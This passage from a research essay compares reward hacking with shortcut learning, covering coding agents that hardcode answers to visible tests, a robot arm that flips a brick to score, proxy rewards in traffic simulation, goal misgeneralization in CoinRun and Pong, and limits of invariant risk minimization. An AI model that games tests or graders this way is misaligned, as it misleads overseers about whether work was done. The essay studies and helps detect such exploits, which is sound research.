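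The gap between visible and hidden test scores is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program. It is more doubtful as a measure of gaming, because an honest program with a bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that this pattern "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking." In its coding experiments, a monitor inspects the code and flags a solution only if it copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. The rate covers only solutions that pass the visible tests, since a solution that fails them has not exploited anything. By contrast, the failures that Zhao and colleagues count include programs whose features work one at a time but do not share data properly. That defect matters to users, but it is a different kind of failure from a 2,900-line table.

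Reading the code does not settle every case either. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogs exploits by coding agents, has a category for behavior specialized to the visible tests. One entry concerns Carbon, a PHP date library. The agent added a check for custom conversion factors because a visible test used them. The code contains no table of answers, and the check might be the right way to handle custom factors in general. The entry lists specialization to the visible tests only as a possibility.

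### A correlation that breaks under optimization

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that closely fits this second choice of target. The paper calls the score a proxy reward and the intended outcome the true reward. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and the *base policy* represents the ordinary behavior the designer had in mind, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

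In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed as a proxy, which is reasonable because the two go together in normal traffic. The optimized cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely and average speed rises, but the drivers stuck on the ramps never get to work. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and its median fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380 under the optimized one. Training directly on the true reward gave −930. Optimizing the proxy also left the true reward below the base policy's in all four of their other settings, including insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions.

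Laidlaw and colleagues do not use the vocabulary of invariance, but the two policies can easily be treated as environments and the correlation as the relation that fails to carry over. The traffic case differs from the cow example because optimizing the proxy takes the cars into the situations where the proxy is misleading, whereas a classifier's reliance on grass does not put cows on beaches. A tester therefore cannot collect environments beforehand and assume that later ones will resemble them.

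Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far a correlated proxy can support optimization. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize policies for straying from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the best penalized policy reached −1,150, about half the base policy's total commute time.

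The theorem does not apply if the new policy does things that the base policy never does. If the base day-counting agent has never written a table of answers, then even a record of scores that closely tracked correctness gives no assurance that they will still do so when an agent writes one.

The definition also applies to whole policies rather than single strategies. Suppose the base agent solves 40 of the 100 runs honestly and fails the rest. The newer agent solves 60 honestly and writes 30 tables. It produces more correct programs than the base agent, so by this definition it isn't reward hacking, even though 30 of its programs are exploits. The definition is a sensible way to decide whether the optimization was worth doing, but it doesn't identify the tables as exploits.

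It also does not remove the need to measure the true reward. In their experiment with a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score another model's outputs. They did not train a policy on the larger one for comparison, because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

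### Gaming and improvement

A broken correlation shows that high scores no longer mean what they used to, but it doesn't show what any particular strategy did to cause this. Research on *strategic classification* is more helpful there. Researchers in this field study people who change their features because a classifier is judging them, and they initially assumed that all such changes were a kind of cheating.

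*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this fact for admissions, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues therefore score the classifier against the applicant's original qualities, before any changes. This is right when parents buy unread books, but the model treats an applicant who learns algebra for an entrance exam in exactly the same way, although learning algebra changes the applicant's qualities.

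In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) call a response to a classifier *gaming* if it changes the prediction but not the target, and *improvement* if it causes a positive change in the target. In their running example, a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If skilled people tend to contribute more but contributing doesn't teach programming, an applicant who adds contributions to get hired is gaming. If contributing does teach programming, the same applicant is improving. Contributions and skill could be correlated in either case.

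The distinction therefore rests on a counterfactual question. Given the features this applicant started with, what would her skill have been if she had made the extra contributions? Starting from her actual features matters because they carry information about everything else that affects her skill, which the change is supposed to leave alone. For a classifier f, Miller and colleagues define

improvement(f) = average target after people respond to f − average target before.

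If the result is positive, f encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. There is also a version for people who share the same initial features.

This account works well for the day-counting agent. Starting from an empty file, adding the table raises the score from zero to five but leaves the program incorrect for almost every pair of dates, so it is gaming. Adding the arithmetic changes both the score and the correctness, so it is improvement. Reaching these verdicts doesn't require a second environment. The counterfactual is also unusually easy to test in software, because a tester can delete the table and run the program again, whereas nobody can rerun an applicant's career with more open-source work in it.

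The tester still has to know whether the program became correct, which is the unmeasured outcome. The empty file is also only one possible starting point. Compared with the program that the agent would have written without seeing the tests, which may well have been correct, the table made the outcome worse. The averaged definition also fails to reveal the 30 tables, as the one based on correlation did, because the 60 correct programs are a large improvement over empty files and keep the average high.

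Knowing whether a grader looks at causes or effects of the outcome is not enough to tell whether it is safe, so this check can't replace counterfactuals. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which X causes the target Y, Y causes Z, and the classifier rewards only Z, an effect. If changing X and Z together costs less than changing Z alone, people will raise both, and Y rises along with X. With one suitable choice of costs, X goes up by 1, Z by 2 and the target by 1.

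Passing a test is likewise an effect of being correct, and it is good to reward as long as writing a correct program is the easiest way to pass. The table is easy to write for five visible tests, but the arithmetic is much easier when the tests are fifty thousand random pairs of dates that the agent can't see in advance. The causal relation between correctness and passing is the same in both cases, but the relative difficulty of the two programs changes.

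### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues also prove that reliably rewarding improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Suppose an analyst knows that A and B are directly linked but not which one causes the other. The analyst makes B the target and assumes that people can change A without effort but can't change anything else. If A causes B, some classifier will induce people to change A in a way that raises B, but if B causes A, no classifier can, because changing A has no effect on B. A procedure that finds an improving classifier whenever one exists, and reports failure otherwise, therefore reveals the direction of the link. Running it once for each link gives the direction of every link in the system.

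Observational data alone do not generally determine these directions, so identifying them requires experiments or assumptions. The proof assumes that changing a cause in the right way can always raise its effect on average, which has exceptions. Miller and colleagues also stress that the problem is not hopeless, but that solving it requires causal work, which earlier successful methods must have involved implicitly.

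For day counting, it is easy to identify what causes a program to be correct, since any programmer can see that it's the arithmetic and not the table. This is much harder for tasks such as giving useful medical advice, where experts may disagree about what makes an answer good. A developer who patches the grader for such a task can easily replace one feature that an agent is rewarded for faking with another.

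### Gaming is what makes a feature spurious

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, connect this account back to invariance. Once parents start buying books for the application, some households with 500 books own them only for show, so the average success of children in those households falls. The relation between the feature and the target has changed. If people change only features that cause the target, and the unmeasured causes are independent of those features, the relation stays the same and only the mix of applicants changes. So a feature that does not cause the target may predict well until people begin to game it, at which point it becomes spurious.

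In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask what a classifier gains by using only causal features. Their example is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment. Education, in the example, is only correlated with repayment, because both depend on social background, which the bank can't observe. Each applicant will make an effort to get the loan, up to some limit.

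Suppose that repayment depends on the unobserved background for applicants in a middle range of incomes, and that everyone above a certain higher income repays. Góis and colleagues prove that if every applicant in the middle range is willing to make the effort to reach that higher income, a classifier using only income can classify every applicant correctly. The bank sets a high threshold, the uncertain applicants raise their incomes to meet it, and they then repay. The result still holds if applicants become willing to make more effort. A classifier that gives credit for education encourages applicants to work for a diploma instead, which does not make them more likely to repay.

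The assumption that everyone in doubt can reach certainty is strong. Góis and colleagues also prove a weaker result that drops this assumption and lets outcomes remain partly random. It concerns classifiers trained on data from before anyone adapted. After people adapt, the loss of the best causal classifier stays bounded, while the loss of the best classifier using all features can become arbitrarily large. In simulations, they chose classifiers for one effort budget and tested them with a larger one. The causal classifier kept its performance, but the one that used the spurious feature began to make errors.

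Góis and colleagues write about people, but their effort budget is an appealing stand-in for the amount of optimization behind an agent. A grader that responds only to what makes a program correct should keep working as agents become more capable, while one that responds to other features may work well for years and then fail once an agent can exploit them.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, try to avoid dividing features into causal and spurious ones. They assume that the relation between features and outcomes observed before deployment still holds afterwards, so an applicant who raises her features to some level becomes as likely to succeed as people who were already at that level. Some assumption is necessary because the analyst chooses the classifier before the outcomes after deployment exist. Shrivastava and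 colleagues consider theirs most plausible when the features are skills or substantive credentials rather than signals.

If we applied their assumption to the day-counting agent, a program with a table would have the same 95 percent chance of being correct as any other program that passes. The assumption may be useful for setting a fair standard in a professional exam, but a tester looking for exploits cannot make it, because an exploit is a case in which it is false.

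### Rerunning the program, the model or the training

So far we have used the changed environment to test existing programs. But testers who say they "ran the agent in a patched environment" may have held fixed the finished output, the trained policy that produced it, or the procedure that trained the policy. A drop in score means something different in each case, and published discussions of exploits often leave the difference implicit.

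When the finished output is judged, the tester runs the same program against new tests. Statistical analysts usually can't make this comparison. Peters and colleagues note that an analyst normally observes each unit in only one environment, and so can't tell how it would have fared in another. A program can run in both. The score of the program with the table falls from five out of five to zero. If the new tests are fair, this shows that the program does not do the job and that its old score was misleading. As with the hidden tests of Zhao and colleagues, the tester can't tell from the drop alone whether the cause is a table or an innocent bug.

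The resemblance to a predictor is also closest here, because a day-counting program, like a cow classifier, is a fixed rule that maps inputs to answers. The test makes less sense for outputs meant to work only once. If a tester moved the Lego brick a few centimeters and replayed the exact motions of a robot arm that had done the task as intended, the arm would miss the brick.

To judge the trained policy, the tester gives the same model the task again, with five new visible tests, and lets it write a new program. The model can write a new table of the answers to those tests and score five out of five again. Its habit of copying answers from visible tests is therefore stable across environments that have visible tests, although every program it writes would fail when rerun on other tests.

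The tester can make the score drop only by removing the opportunity to exploit the flaw, for instance by hiding the tests. Suppose the agent then writes correct programs in 20 of the 30 runs in which it previously wrote a table. The pass rate falls only from 90 to 80 percent, although 30 percent of the original programs were exploits. The drop reflects how often the agent needed the flaw to pass, which may be much less often than it used the flaw. Hiding the tests could also lower an honest agent's score, because programmers use visible tests to find their mistakes.

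**The training procedure.** The tester can also train a new policy from scratch in the patched environment. Laidlaw and colleagues made this type of comparison in their traffic experiment, where similar training on two different rewards led to true rewards of −57,380 and −930. This is good evidence that the ramps were blocked because the reward was based on average speed, and not because the algorithm couldn't manage traffic. But it is evidence about the reward, and a drop in score after retraining is weak evidence about any particular policy. If the designers of the brick task had removed the flawed grasping reward without replacing it, a newly trained arm might have learned nothing, and its low score would not have shown that the earlier arm was cheating. If they had measured height at the top face instead, a new arm might have learned to lift the brick and earned the full reward, but the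 old arm would still have been flipping it.

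## Are the shortcuts that agents learn the same thing as exploits?

Reinforcement learning agents often choose the right action by relying on a spurious feature, a cue that merely happens to accompany that action. Researchers have shown this by changing the environment and watching what the agent does, much as a tester would look for an exploit. But in most of these cases the score measured what the designers wanted, so the agents probably were not exploiting anything.

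### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, an early video game modeled on table tennis, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its points minus its opponent's. It is hard to think of a way to get a high score without playing well.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose each action through a chain of simple comparisons that a person can read. One of their Pong agents compared the height of its own paddle with the height of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle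 may be the more reliable cue.

To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Their agent fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary neural networks. Heat maps of what mattered to those networks had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues then trained an agent that received no information about the opponent, and it could play against the invisible opponent. Nobody could have identified which agent used the shortcut from their scores in ordinary Pong, where the new agent scored 17.5 and the agent that used the opponent's paddle scored 17.2.

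They describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the possibility. Agents in that study did better when they trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only part of the time. The study still advises against matching the more successful agents against human players, because those agents probably infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle.

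A failure under new conditions might just mean that the new conditions are harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore looked for changes that make Atari games easier, or at least no harder, for people. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. They tested six training algorithms. With five of them, the agents' scores fell from between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18. These included PPO, one of the most widely used algorithms, with a drop from 18 to −15. With the sixth, IMPALA, the score fell only from 9 to 6. About 130 people each practiced one of 15 games and then played both the original and a changed version. Their average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the games, including Pong.

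All six algorithms had the same reward, so the reward did not force any of them to learn the shortcut, though it gave them no incentive to avoid it.

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, explain the difference in causal terms. Whether the agent returns the ball depends on where the ball is, and the opponent's paddle is only correlated with that. Their own program, which tries to recover a game's rules from recordings, made a related mistake. It produced the rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, which is simpler than the real rule and nearly always right. Among other remedies, they suggest intervening on the ball's speed and checking whether the paddle's movement changes directly.

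### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels that varied widely but always had the coin at the far right, against a wall. The agent became good at these levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

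Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often in the test, and doing so in more levels reduced the misses further.

It is less clear what the agent had learned to pursue instead. To test whether it was running to the right or heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The coin had therefore been replaced by one thing in the agent's behavior and another in its reward estimates.

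An agent can also learn a shortcut from an imperfect correlation. In another of their games, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so a key was nearly always worth having. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect unneeded keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

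### Habits that create a correlation

In Pong and CoinRun, the correlation existed before the agent did. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can also create such a correlation through its own behavior.

Suau and colleagues' main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal, which tells it where to go and then disappears. The reward is 1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. A well-trained agent doesn't need to remember the signal along the way, because it takes the upper route after one signal and the lower route after the other, so it can tell from its position which signal it saw. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose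 the right goal.

They call this *policy confounding*, because the policy is what links the position to the signal. If the two signals are equally likely, then for a fully trained agent

average reward, given that the agent is at the green goal = 1

average reward, given do(the agent is at the green goal) = 0

leaving aside the cost of the steps. The "do" means that somebody puts the agent there regardless of the signal, so that the goal is right half the time and wrong half the time. In general, a policy confounds an agent's summary of its situation if observing that summary and imposing it lead to different predictions about the reward or about what happens next.

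The habit forms late in training. PPO's results on the icy maze improved at first, then got worse once the agent had settled on its routes. PPO learns only from what the current policy does. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, performed optimally on the ice when it kept its last 100,000 experiences but got worse when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20 percent of the agent's actions with random ones protected PPO in this maze, but not in another task with a key and a door. All the tasks were tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones.

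Policy confounding makes it hard to find spurious features by comparing environments. Suppose a tester recorded the same well-trained agent in many mazes that differed in color or length but had no ice. Position would predict the right goal perfectly in every maze, so the tester would mistake it for an invariant feature. The tester has to disturb the agent's behavior to reveal that position is spurious, and the icy maze does this without creating any situation that was impossible in the original.

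### Needless web searches

A shortcut can also leave the final result intact. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which running code helps. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer. In one training run, every factual question came with a line that looked like a label from a web index. The label did not affect whether a search was necessary.

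After training, the model searched the web on 40.1 percent of grade-school math problems that carried the label and 0.9 percent of the same problems without it. On harder math problems, the rates were 22.6 and 2.7 percent. In separate training runs, two other cues raised the search rate by 8 to 22 percentage points.

Accuracy on the grade-school problems was 83.0 percent with the label and 84.4 percent without it. A perturbation test that measured only accuracy would have barely detected a difference, although the model's behavior had changed drastically. With a different cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, accuracy did fall, from 93.4 to 81.6 percent.

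Yang and colleagues also varied how closely this second cue matched the task in training. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on math problems.

| Share of cued training questions that called for search | Added searches, harder problems | Added searches, grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
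| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanished as the cue's accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent. Each row comes from a single training run, and other cues may have a different threshold or none. In CoinRun, exceptions in only 2 percent of the levels helped a lot. Here, a cue that was wrong 20 percent of the time still produced most of the needless searches on the easier problems.

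Attaching code-like cues to the math problems in training did not produce a comparable rise in needless use of code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got much better at the math. Its accuracy on math stayed between 45 and 50 percent during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, so there was no reliable habit of using code for a cue to trigger. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more prone to shortcuts as they become more competent. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and two tools, one of which the model hardly learned to use.

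Yang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The cues then added at most 0.3 points to the search rate, and accuracy on grade-school problems with the web-index label was 92.8 percent instead of 83.0. The needless searches were not an exploit, because they had never increased the model's reward. A designer who cares about the resources that searches use could still reasonably say that the original reward was wrong.

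### A correct score and a wrong one

Unlike an exploiting agent, the CoinRun agent never scored well without achieving the intended outcome. In the training levels it reached the coin and earned its reward, and in the altered levels it missed the coin and earned nothing. The Pong agent likewise won when it scored well and lost when it didn't. In both games the score remained a reliable sign of the intended outcome. The brick-flipping robot arm, by contrast, scored well without achieving the intended outcome, even in the environment its designers had built.

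Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure *goal misgeneralization*. An agent in new conditions may simply break down and get stuck, or it may go on acting competently toward the wrong thing, and the term covers only the latter. To make this precise, they compare two ways of explaining the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here p_agent averages over the reward functions R that a goal-directed agent might pursue, p_device averages over fixed rules of behavior d that have no goal, and η is the prior weight on each possibility. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the changed environment, its reward is low and p_agent is on average greater than p_device.

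In a small grid maze where both quantities could be computed, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. A policy that found the goal wherever it was also had a probability of 0.9999, so only the low reward separates misgeneralization from success. Because the definition requires a low reward, it excludes a strategy that keeps earning a high reward through a flaw, as well as a needless search that ends in a correct answer. The Pong agent is a borderline case, since one could describe it as competently lining up with the opponent's paddle or as bad at Pong.

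In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term so that it also applies outside reinforcement learning. A model misgeneralizes in this sense if it can achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behavior fits some other goal. They distinguish the designers' intended goal, the objective used in training, and the objective that the system's behavior reveals. Specification gaming, their term for exploits, comes from a gap between the intended goal and the training objective. Goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the training objective and the behavior, when the feedback is correct but compatible with more than one goal.

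One of their agents learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too and did far worse than a random agent. It could observe the penalties it was collecting, so the failure was not caused by an incorrect or hidden score.

Shah and colleagues also describe a case they cannot classify. InstructGPT, a language model trained from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training included few harmful requests, then the goal "be informative" fitted nearly all the feedback, and the model misgeneralized. But the people who rated its answers had been told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice, in which case the feedback was wrong. The model would give the same advice in both cases,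 so only the training record could show which explanation is correct.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, thinks misgeneralized and misspecified goals are variations of one problem, because in both cases the designer has failed to communicate an implicit understanding of the goal. CoinRun fits this view, since the designer chose training levels that rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally. According to Armstrong, a suitably built agent can learn which goal is correct from a single answer, in which a person picks the more valuable of two pictured situations.

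This seems to describe the designer's mistake correctly, but the two failures need different repairs. More varied levels help the CoinRun agent because a correct score stops rewarding it for running right when the coin is somewhere else. In the brick task, varying the bricks, the table and the lighting while still measuring the bottom face would probably have produced an arm that flips bricks more reliably. A developer who watches the score after deployment will notice the CoinRun failure but not the flipped brick, which still scores as a success. The two failures can also combine, as when a reward model learns a shortcut and the agent it trains exploits it.

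### A kangaroo without monkeys

The Atari game Kangaroo shows that a fall in score reveals little about which failure occurred. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse and colleagues trained one agent that averaged 2,777 points, close to the human reference score of 3,035, without completing the levels. When they added a reward for moving toward the joey, the agent completed them.

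If we take the rescue as the intended outcome, the punching is a specification exploit. It would still score in any version of the game that kept the monkeys and the points for hitting them. Blüml and colleagues effectively patched the game by removing the monkeys and coconuts, so that the mother could walk safely to her joey. In this version, people's scores went up, but the average score of the agents trained with PPO fell from 13,525 to 0.

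| Agent | Score before | Intended outcome before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (PPO) | 18 | Achieved | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches | −15 |
| Kangaroo (PPO) | 13,525 | Probably neglected | No monkeys or coconuts | 0 |
| Grade-school math | 84.4% | Achieved | Web-index label added | 83.0% |

The collapses in Pong and Kangaroo look alike, although the Pong agent had been winning the game as intended and the Kangaroo agent had probably not been rescuing the joey. This is uncertain because Delfosse and colleagues measured level completion in their own agents, not in this one. The zero in Kangaroo could even be due to a shortcut, since an agent that had learned to climb only when monkeys were in sight would also fail without them.

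A change of environment therefore reveals a shortcut if it breaks the correlation and the score depends on the shortcut. The score depended on the shortcut in Pong, but the needless searches hardly affected it in their case. A change reveals an exploit only if it disturbs the flaw. To tell the two apart, a tester has to know whether the agent was achieving the intended outcome before the change. The tester can tell this from the score in Pong, but in Kangaroo somebody has to check whether the mother reaches her joey in the unmodified game.

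## How many environments, and which, do invariance methods need?

Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo could reveal only a dependence on the monkeys. To find everything a strategy depends on, a tester would have to make more changes. In Colored MNIST, the task of sorting digits colored red or green, invariant risk minimization (IRM) needed only two training environments to discard color, but color was the only spurious feature. A photograph or a programming task may contain thousands, and the known theorems are much less encouraging about how many environments would then be needed.

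### One environment more than there are spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model with two groups of features. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and in environment e

invariant features = y · μ_c + noise with variance σ_c²

environmental features = y · μ_e + noise with variance σ_e²

The averages μ_c and the variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² change between environments, so the environmental features are spurious. The learning method receives only a mixture of all the features, much as a camera turns an animal's shape and its background into pixels. It gets unlimited data from each environment, with each example labeled by environment.

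Except in some degenerate cases, IRM recovers the ideal predictor, which uses only the invariant features, if the mixture is linear and there are more training environments than environmental features. With an equal number or fewer environments, the best solution to IRM's problem generally uses environmental features. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) calls the number of training environments that a method needs its *environment complexity*.

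Two environments can be too few for IRM to rule out spurious features, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose pictures of cows and camels have two environmental features, greenness and brightness, each with noise of variance 1. Cows average +2 on greenness and +1 on brightness in the first country, and +1 and +2 in the second. Camels average the negatives of these numbers. Each feature alone is more reliable in one country than in the other, so IRM would reject it. But the sum of the two features averages +3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in each country, so the sum satisfies IRM's condition exactly, although it contains no information about the animal's shape.

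In general, a weighted sum of environmental features escapes detection if its average, divided by σ_e², is the same in every environment. Each environment contributes one equation, and the weights are the unknowns. The equations usually have a nonzero solution if there are no more environments than features, but with one more environment than features, the only solution is usually for every weight to be zero.

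The spurious solution can also be more accurate in training than the ideal one. Suppose the animal's shape averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, again with noise of variance 1. If cows and camels are equally common, a classifier that uses shape is right 84 percent of the time, and one that uses the sum of greenness and brightness is right 98 percent of the time. In a third country where cows average −2 for greenness and −1 for brightness, the classifier based on the sum would be right only 2 percent of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that when there are too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition, and that it beats the ideal predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough.

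An agent's success could similarly depend on a combination of details that stays the same across all of a tester's patches, even though each detail varies. Its high score would then make it look more reliable than an honest agent. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic data to have far fewer environments than environmental features, so this case is not unusual.

### Diversity matters more than number

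A third country where cows average +2 on both features would show that the sum varies between countries, because it would average 4 there instead of 3. Even a hundred more countries would not show this if the two averages always added up to 3, as they do when cows average +3 and 0.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make this precise for a similar linear model, in which the label shifts the spurious features by an amount that can differ between environments. The invariant features are identifiable, barring exact cancellations, if the differences in these shifts between pairs of environments cover every direction in the space of spurious features. This takes at least one more environment than there are spurious features, the same number as before, although fewer can be enough when the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern. If the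 shifts are the same in every environment, the invariant features can't be identified from any amount of data.

Zhou and colleagues also show how diversity affects the amount of data required. Let d be the number of features, k the number of invariant ones, E the number of environments, and γ a measure of how much the spurious relations differ between environments. If the differences cover all directions well enough, then

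examples needed per environment ∝ k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

Doubling γ therefore saves as much data as quadrupling the number of environments. In simulations with 20 features, the method correctly identified 20 percent of the invariant features when γ was 0.1, which is about the level of random choice, and all of them when γ was 0.6.

Patel distinguishes two ways in which environments can be too similar. In the wheat example, if every region had the same price policy, the link from yield to price would stay stable, and price could be mistaken for a cause. If every region used fertilizer in the same way, an analyst could leave fertilizer out without making the prediction unstable, and would fail to identify it as a cause. Variation in price policy does not make up for a lack of variation in fertilizer use, and vice versa. Even causes that vary can be missed if one of them pushes the target to a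 level where the others stop mattering, as a flood might do to a harvest. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) lists related conditions, which also exclude cases where spurious features exactly compensate for missing invariant ones.

Adding one well-chosen environment is sometimes enough to narrow the possible answers to one. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small two-feature examples in which two environments leave two answers and a third environment leaves only one.

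For the day-counting agent, likewise, hiding the visible tests once would be more informative than replacing them fifty times.

### A predictor that behaves well only near the training environments

Cameras do not mix features linearly. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor to demonstrate a worse problem that arises when the mixture can be any function that preserves all the information.

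They draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but uses all the features outside them, as ordinary training (ERM) would. In many dimensions, random noise nearly always lands at about the same distance from its center, so a ball slightly larger than that distance contains almost all the examples. With 1,000 environmental features, noise of variance 1, and a squared radius 1.5 times the typical squared distance, their bound implies that fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside the balls.

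This predictor matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data, and its invariance penalty is tiny because only the examples outside the balls contribute to it. It has a lower error than the ideal predictor on those few examples, so it can even score better on the training objective. But in a new environment that is far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one trained by ERM. If the environmental features there are strongly enough associated with the wrong label, it is wrong at least about 97.5 percent of the time.

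The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can effectively memorize them. The example is still worrying for anyone who tests agents, because an agent could pass every test in the patched environments by doing its task as intended in conditions that resemble them, and exploit the flaw everywhere else.

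Whether stability extends to unseen environments depends on how the environments are related. Kamath and colleagues study problems with finitely many possible inputs. They prove that if the probabilities vary very smoothly with the environment's settings (as analytic functions), almost any two environments are enough to identify every relation that is invariant across the whole family. If the probabilities are merely continuous, a relation can hold in infinitely many training environments and still fail outside the range they cover. There is little reason to expect software patches to form such a smooth family, since a bug is usually either present or absent.

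### Why the practical version can keep the wrong feature

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1, the simplified version of IRM that developers use in practice, can fail on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, whose inputs stand for shape and color. In the failure case, shape does not match the label in 10 percent of examples in every environment. Color does not match the label in 20 percent of examples in one training environment, 25 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. The table gives the losses as half the average squared error. "Practical IRM" means the simplified condition enforced exactly.

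| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Practical IRM does worse in the test than ERM, the method it was supposed to improve on, because color changes its confidence more than that of the other two trained predictors. All three still choose between +1 and −1 by shape, so each is right 90 percent of the time.

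The algebra is short enough to follow. Write a for the prediction when shape and color both indicate +1, and b for the prediction when shape indicates +1 and color indicates −1. The other two predictions are −a and −b. If color disagrees with the label with probability β, the simplified condition is

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

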